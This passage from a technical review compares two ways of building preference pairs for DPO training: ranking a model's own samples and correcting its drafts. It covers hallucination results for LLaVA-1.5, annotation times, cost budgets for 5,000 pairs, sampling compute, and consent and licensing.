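OPA-DPO lowered the 7B model's coverage from 51.6% to 47.9%. Since coverage rose in the first stage, the loss came entirely from DPO, and the image term was responsible for much of it. When Yang and colleagues removed that term, coverage was 50.7% instead of 47.9% for the 7B model and 53.1% instead of 48.3% for the 13B model. When they made the term five times as strong, the 7B model's hallucination rate fell to 9.3% and its coverage to 43.5%, and over a fifth of its answers ended in endless repetition. A developer can evidently reduce hallucination by strengthening this term, without changing the corrections, but coverage falls too.

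The missing details are sometimes important. In one picture, a young man sits on concrete steps and looks at his phone. The descriptions from the untrained model and from the model after the first stage both included the phone. After DPO, the description included the man's sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti on the step, but not the phone, even though looking at it is the only thing he is doing. Yang and colleagues say omitted details are often not central to the image, which seems too generous here.

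The model also became more cautious about answering yes when asked whether an object is present. Its yes answers were right 95.6% of the time, up from 89.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it missed more objects that were there. RLAIF-V had nearly the same effect, so this caution isn't specific to corrections. On a general test of helpfulness, OPA-DPO, RLAIF-V and the untrained model all scored between 83.0 and 83.5.

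Coverage also affects the comparison with RLAIF-V. OPA-DPO's lead on AMBER is 4.6 points, or about 46 descriptions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But without the image term, OPA-DPO had a hallucination rate of 15.4% and a coverage of 50.7%, almost the same as RLAIF-V's 16.2% and 50.4%. This suggests that much of the lead came from making the model more cautious, although the comparison is imperfect because 15.7% of the answers in that version fell into repetition. RLAIF-V was ahead by seven points on MMHal-Bench and OPA-DPO by three on Object HalBench, but with only 96 and 300 items in these benchmarks, neither gap is large enough to show which method is better.

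### Where the ground-truth answers came from

Yang and colleagues drew their 4,800 examples from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its preferred answers as the ground truth. In *RLAIF-V*, these were samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B or OmniLMM-12B that had scored higher than another sample, and no person had written or checked them. The instructions to GPT-4V accordingly described the answer as an approximate ideal that might be incomplete or wrong.

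OPA-DPO showed these ranked winners to GPT-4V while it made its corrections, trained the model to imitate them in the first stage, and used them as half of the chosen answers in the second. OPA-DPO therefore combines ranking and correction, so its lead over RLAIF-V can't show that correcting is better than ranking.

The figures of 4,800 and 16,000 examples are misleading for the same reason. Before Yang and colleagues began, someone had already sampled several answers to each of their prompts and had a labeler model check the claims. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4V, which is stronger than RLAIF-V's labeler. If some of the winners came from OmniLMM-12B, LLaVA-1.5 was partly learning from a model that hallucinated far less even before training.

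Yang and colleagues removed the image term, the weights and other parts of the loss one at a time, but always kept both the ranked winners and the corrections as chosen answers. Training once on each set alone, with the same two stages, would show what each contributes, provided GPT-4V made the corrections without seeing the winners.

### Ranking with a test for clean answers

When answers are ranked, as in RLAIF-V, the one with the fewest errors may still contain some. To address this, Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, to predict whether an answer contains any hallucination. They trained it on 8,400 answers labeled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that was given a list of the objects in each image and a reference answer. On new examples, the classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 90% of the time.

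LLaVA-1.5 answered each prompt five times. A prompt was used only if the classifier judged at least one answer free of hallucinations and found hallucinations in at least one other. The cleanest answer became the chosen one, and the worst became the rejected one. The classifier also saw the dataset's reference answer, so its labels added outside knowledge even though LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers in every pair.

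This was the second of two rounds, and the researchers wanted it to teach the model to write longer answers. In the first round, the chosen answer came from the dataset and the rejected one was hallucinated by the model. The researchers then tried several versions of the second round.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 61% |
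| First round only | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, dataset answers as chosen | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, own samples, no prompts dropped | 19.0% | 65% |
| Second round, own samples, uniform prompts dropped | 13.7% | 34% |
| The same, with more weight on uncertain pairs | 12.3% | 30% |

Replacing the model's own chosen answers with dataset answers raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.67% to 24.33%, or from 41 descriptions with hallucinations to 73. This is strong evidence that the model's own clean answers work better than new external ones. The result doesn't count against corrections, because the dataset answers kept none of the text of LLaVA-1.5's drafts. Some of them were probably human corrections, since many of the prompts came from the RLHF-V data, but they corrected other models' text.

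The external answers also halved the rate that remained after the first round, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that training on such data leaves a model's dominant hallucinations in place. And since the first round used external answers too, the experiment can't show how the model's own samples would have performed from the start.

Keeping all the prompts, instead of dropping some, nearly doubled the data but made the model worse on both benchmarks, and on MMHal-Bench it did no better than the untrained model. When every sample is faulty, the chosen answer is faulty too, and DPO may reinforce its mistakes. The figures also imply that on nearly half the prompts the classifier found all five answers clean or all five faulty. A corrector could have helped on the prompts with five faulty answers, but the method drops them.

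Yu, Xu and colleagues list OPA-DPO at 14.0% on Object HalBench and RLAIF-V at 14.7%, both slightly worse than their own 12.3%. Gaps this small mean little, particularly between papers. Yu, Xu and colleagues give an AMBER hallucination rate of 28.6% for a model trained with POVID, which uses planted errors, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 34.3%. The two papers' coverage figures for OPA-DPO also differ by 2.4 points.

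### How far the results carry

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and originally invented objects in more than half of its detailed descriptions. Work on newer models has partly moved on to other questions. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using two copies of each model. The copies discuss which of two answers people preferred. If both choose correctly, one copy tries to improve the preferred answer. The other then compares the new version with the preferred answer, and the result is used as the reward.

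The improved answer resembles a correction that the model writes itself, although it starts from the better answer and is never used in a DPO pair. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method averaged higher than DPO and two reinforcement learning methods on tests of safety, open-ended help and general skill. Zou and colleagues compared training methods rather than sources of data, so their results don't show whether ranking or correction suits these models better.

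The requirement that the data include the model's own mistakes should apply however good the model is, but the sizes of the gains probably won't carry over to better models. If a model hallucinates in only 5% of its answers, five samples will include both a clean and a faulty answer for at most about 23% of prompts, and most of the data would fail the test used by Yu, Xu and colleagues.

Benchmarks based on common objects are less informative for such models, which may make their errors on small print, charts or spatial relations. These experiments also concern text about still images, so they are a weak guide to systems that generate images, video or speech. A fair test would have one checker rank a current model's samples and correct its drafts on the same prompts. It would then compare the models trained on each kind of data at equal coverage.

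## What each source costs

To make a preference pair, a developer pays for drafts, for judgment and sometimes for new text. The two sources divide these costs differently.

| Cost | Self-ranked pair | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Two or more answers, often five | One answer |
| Judging | The ranker reads every sample | The corrector reads one draft and finds its faults |
| Writing | None | Edits by a person or a model |
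| Setting up | Training a reward model, downloading an open one or paying for a judge | Hiring and instructing editors, or paying for a stronger model |
| Checking | Second opinions on close calls | A second reader to look for new mistakes |
| When the model changes | Sampling and ranking again | Correcting new drafts |

### Annotators' time

In a rare measured comparison, CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to rank two long answers, and 455 seconds to rank them and also mark the passages they liked or disliked. Marking passages therefore added only about 9% to the annotation time.

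Reading explains much of this. The highlighted passages alone came to about 415 words per answer, though words in overlapping highlights may be counted twice. At 240 words a minute, two such answers take about 208 seconds to read, which is half the time spent on ranking. The annotators also had to read a difficult question and skim a source document, and by then they knew most of what they disliked about the answers.

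Even so, 36 seconds is surprisingly little. Annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair of answers and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which leaves 3.5 seconds per highlight. Either marking replaced some of the deliberation that ranking requires, or the two timings aren't fully comparable. CH-Wang and colleagues favor the first explanation, since people who rank answers must already work out their reasons.

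Marks would add proportionally more time to a shorter task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took about 57 seconds per item to give a plain judgment, so another 36 seconds would have added 63%. When the evaluators explained their reasoning aloud afterwards, the total rose to between 333 and 365 seconds. Feedback probably takes little extra time only if people give it during reading they have to do anyway.

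Ranking yields one pair, whereas marking yields an average of 10.4: the ranked pair and one for each of the 4.7 disliked passages in each answer. Marking therefore takes 44 seconds per pair, but this figure makes it look more efficient than it is, because most of the pairs are successive versions of the same two answers and overlap heavily. If only the complete rewrites count, marking yields two pairs in 455 seconds, or 228 seconds each, which is still only a little over half the time needed for a ranked pair.

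Good timings of full human editing are hard to find, but the same data allow a rough estimate. The average highlight was 79 words long, so an editor who replaced 4.7 such passages would write about 370 words. At an assumed 20 words a minute, that would take 19 minutes, plus about 4 minutes of reading. Correcting one wrong number would take seconds once the editor had found it. The time needed for human correction therefore depends mostly on how much the editor rewrites.

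The effort of editing also affects the quality of the edits. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people write feedback on each answer and a separate group edit the answers. Some editors ignored the feedback and made their own changes. When the researchers inspected such disagreements, the people who wrote the feedback were right much more often, probably because editors who admit to a major fault have to fix it. These bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while their replacements added 33. At least 3,274 answers needed a second edit, so a developer who pays per edit should expect to pay twice for some answers.

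Meta made corrections to the preferred answer optional for its image data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to a trade-off between volume and quality.

### A budget for 5,000 pairs

The following budget compares human ranking, human marks with model rewrites, correction by a stronger model, and ranking of five samples by a reward model. It uses the timings from CH-Wang and colleagues and these assumptions:

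- A prompt with its source document has 2,000 tokens, and an answer has 600. The prompts are free, and every prompt yields a usable pair.
- Annotators cost $30 an hour, including fees, and one person judges each item.
- The model being trained has 8 billion parameters. It runs on a rented processor that costs $3 an hour, writes 2,000 tokens a second across many answers at once, and reads 10,000 a second. The reward model is an open one of the same size and reads at the same speed.
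- The corrector is Claude Opus 5.5. For each draft it reads 3,000 tokens, including instructions, and writes 1,600, of which 1,000 are reasoning. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists this model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for batch jobs, half the normal price.

The pay, rental price and processor speeds are round guesses.

| Scheme | Hours of human work | Total | Per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
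| People rank two drafts | 582 | $17,500 | $3.49 |
| People mark faults, model rewrites (complete rewrites only) | 316 | $9,500 | $1.90 |
| The same, counting all 10.4 pairs | 61 | $1,800 | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 corrects one draft | 0 | $112 | $0.022 |
| Reward model ranks five samples | 0 | $13 | $0.0025 |

The figures for the human schemes exclude computing, which would add less than $20. On the same assumptions, full human editing at 23 minutes an answer would cost about $57,000. Simpler tasks are far cheaper. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) paid $0.25 for each comparison of two short summaries. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons would cost $1,250, or $3,750 if three people judged each pair, as they did in that study.

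Whether people or models do the work affects the cost far more than whether they rank or correct. The reward model is cheap because it is small and gives only a score. If Opus 5.5 ranked the five samples instead, with the same amount of reasoning, it would cost about $111, almost exactly as much as having it correct one draft. A developer who needs a strong judge because the answers are hard to rank therefore saves almost nothing by ranking instead of correcting.

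Which source is cheaper also depends on how difficult the prompt is. Sampling and scoring one more answer costs about $0.0005, so one correction costs as much as 47 extra samples. If the model gets a point right less than about once in 50 attempts, having Opus correct a draft is cheaper than sampling until a right answer appears, as long as Opus can supply the right answer. Above that rate, sampling is cheaper if the reward model scores the right answer above the wrong ones.

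These amounts are small because 5,000 pairs is a small dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million existing pairs. It reports that an initial attempt to sample new answers to the collected prompts did not scale within the budget. At the rate in the table, five scored samples for each of 40 million prompts would cost $100,000.

### What a fixed budget buys

With $5,000, a developer could buy about 1,400 human rankings, 2,600 complete rewrites based on human marks, 220,000 corrections by Opus or 2 million pairs ranked by the reward model. Few developers have 2 million suitable prompts, so with the last two schemes most would run out of prompts before spending all the money.

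Among the human schemes, a smaller set of corrections can be a better use of annotators' time than a larger set of rankings. By the estimates above, a full human edit takes about 3.2 times as long as a ranking, so it is worth the extra time if one corrected pair improves the model as much as 3.2 ranked pairs. In *RLHF-V*, one correction was worth about 11 rankings, though those rankings were of another model's answers. Pairs made from marked passages are worthwhile even if each improves the model no more than a ranked pair, because they take less time than rankings and trained a better model in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues.

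CH-Wang and colleagues suggest ways to make marking even cheaper, such as showing annotators one answer instead of two or asking them to mark only the one or two worst passages. Showing one answer should save the most because annotators would have less to read. But they note that people may read carefully because they have to compare two answers.

When models do most of the work, human time is better spent on checking. At 228 seconds an answer, a person could check 1,000 of the 5,000 Opus corrections for about $1,900. This is 17 times the price of all 5,000 corrections, but it would show how often correctors wrongly change true statements, which published studies have not measured.

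Models can also make checking faster. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models first judged whether each answer to an objective question was correct, and annotators then read the answers alongside those verdicts. In a human check of objective questions, agreement was 93% for labels made by people and models together, 81% for people alone and 75% for models alone. The combined method also retrieved similar labeled examples for the models, so the improvement did not come only from combining people and models.

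### Repeating the work

The prices above are for one round. Three rounds would cost about $38 with the reward model, $340 with Opus and $52,000 with human ranking. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta updated the pool of models behind its image comparisons every week, which only a developer with a standing team of annotators can afford.

Another option is to pay people once and train a model on their work. An open reward model does this for ranking. Wang and colleagues did the same for correction, using 81,642 answers with human feedback and 14,461 human edits to train one model that criticizes answers and another that edits them. At first, the editing model often returned the draft unchanged. They suspect it learned to copy because human editors keep most of a draft's opening words, so copying gives a low training loss. To try to correct this, they trained the model further to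 prefer good edits over bad or missing ones, which required collecting more data.

### The computing overhead of repeated sampling

Online DPO requires sampling and training in every round. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the total computation in exaflops ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). They trained Llama-3-8B with each method for three rounds, sampling two answers per question. The score is an average over nine benchmarks with known answers.

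| Questions used in each round | Exaflops | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.8 | 42.4 |
| Best 30%, selected after answering all | 10.8 | 42.7 |
| 30%, selected before answering (DOTA) | 6.0 | 42.8 |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 |

The first two rows imply that training took about 12.9 exaflops, while generating and scoring the answers took about 6.9. Selecting pairs afterwards reduces only the training compute, because the model has already answered every question. With five samples instead of two, generation would take about 17 exaflops, more than training.

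DOTA, their method, avoids most of the generation by grouping similar questions. It answers a few questions from a group and calculates

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

for each resulting pair. A high value means that the model finds the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. DOTA then takes more questions from groups with high average values, with a bonus for groups it has seldom tried, much like the rule in Misra and colleagues' late ensemble. To make the groups useful, it first answers 3% of the questions and trains the grouping model to place questions together if they lead to similar pairs.

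The results are good, since a random selection of the same size scored 3.5 points lower. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that pairs with a high value produce larger gradients, is less convincing, because the DPO gradient depends on how the log-probabilities change with the parameters, not on their size. When a round begins, the gradient factor is one half for every pair. The measure also favors long chosen answers. If each token has a log-probability of −0.5, a pair with 300 chosen and 100 rejected tokens scores 100, whatever the answers contain.

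DOTA saves a modest amount of money at this scale. At the reading speed assumed in the budget, it would cost about $31, compared with about $100 for the full run. The real costs would be higher because processors generate text less efficiently than they read it. A threefold saving matters much more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or for a developer who samples heavily. Xiao and colleagues list the cost of sampling among the limitations of their method. Its gains shrank as they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, while the cost of sampling grew 40-fold, to about $470 for 5,000 prompts on the budget's assumptions.

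### Consent, privacy and licenses

Misra and colleagues describe user edits as "freely generated", but the edits come with private material. In their example of a writing assistant, the context includes the user's document, calendar information and environment variables (settings that sometimes contain passwords). A developer has to get permission to train on these records and remove what the model must not learn.

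Removing private information can damage the training data. If the developer deletes the calendar but keeps an edited email that mentions Tuesday's meeting, the model learns to invent meetings. Jeong and colleagues found the same problem in clinicians' notes, but here the privacy filter causes it.

Public data need some cleaning, though less than private documents. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a model scanned all 40 million pairs for personal information and flagged 28,197. People checked a sample and found no genuine personal information among the pairs with the two lowest sensitivity scores. Of the remaining 4,739, over 93% contained only indirect details such as ages or invented usernames. Private documents would presumably contain far more personal information.

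Consent is simpler with paid annotators. Wang and colleagues obtained it from every annotator through the two companies that supplied them, and told annotators to skip tasks that contained personal information. Licensing took more effort. They wanted to release their data for commercial use, so they chose models whose licenses allowed this and signed a contract with Mistral to use and publish the answers of two other models. In the conversations they had collected, they also replaced ChatGPT's turns with turns from other models.

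When a developer buys corrections from a commercial model, the chosen answers are that model's text. The developer should check the provider's terms before paying for 5,000 corrections, because replacing them later would mean repeating the whole job. Ranking samples from the model being trained avoids outside text in the answers, but the licenses of the starting model and the reward model still apply.
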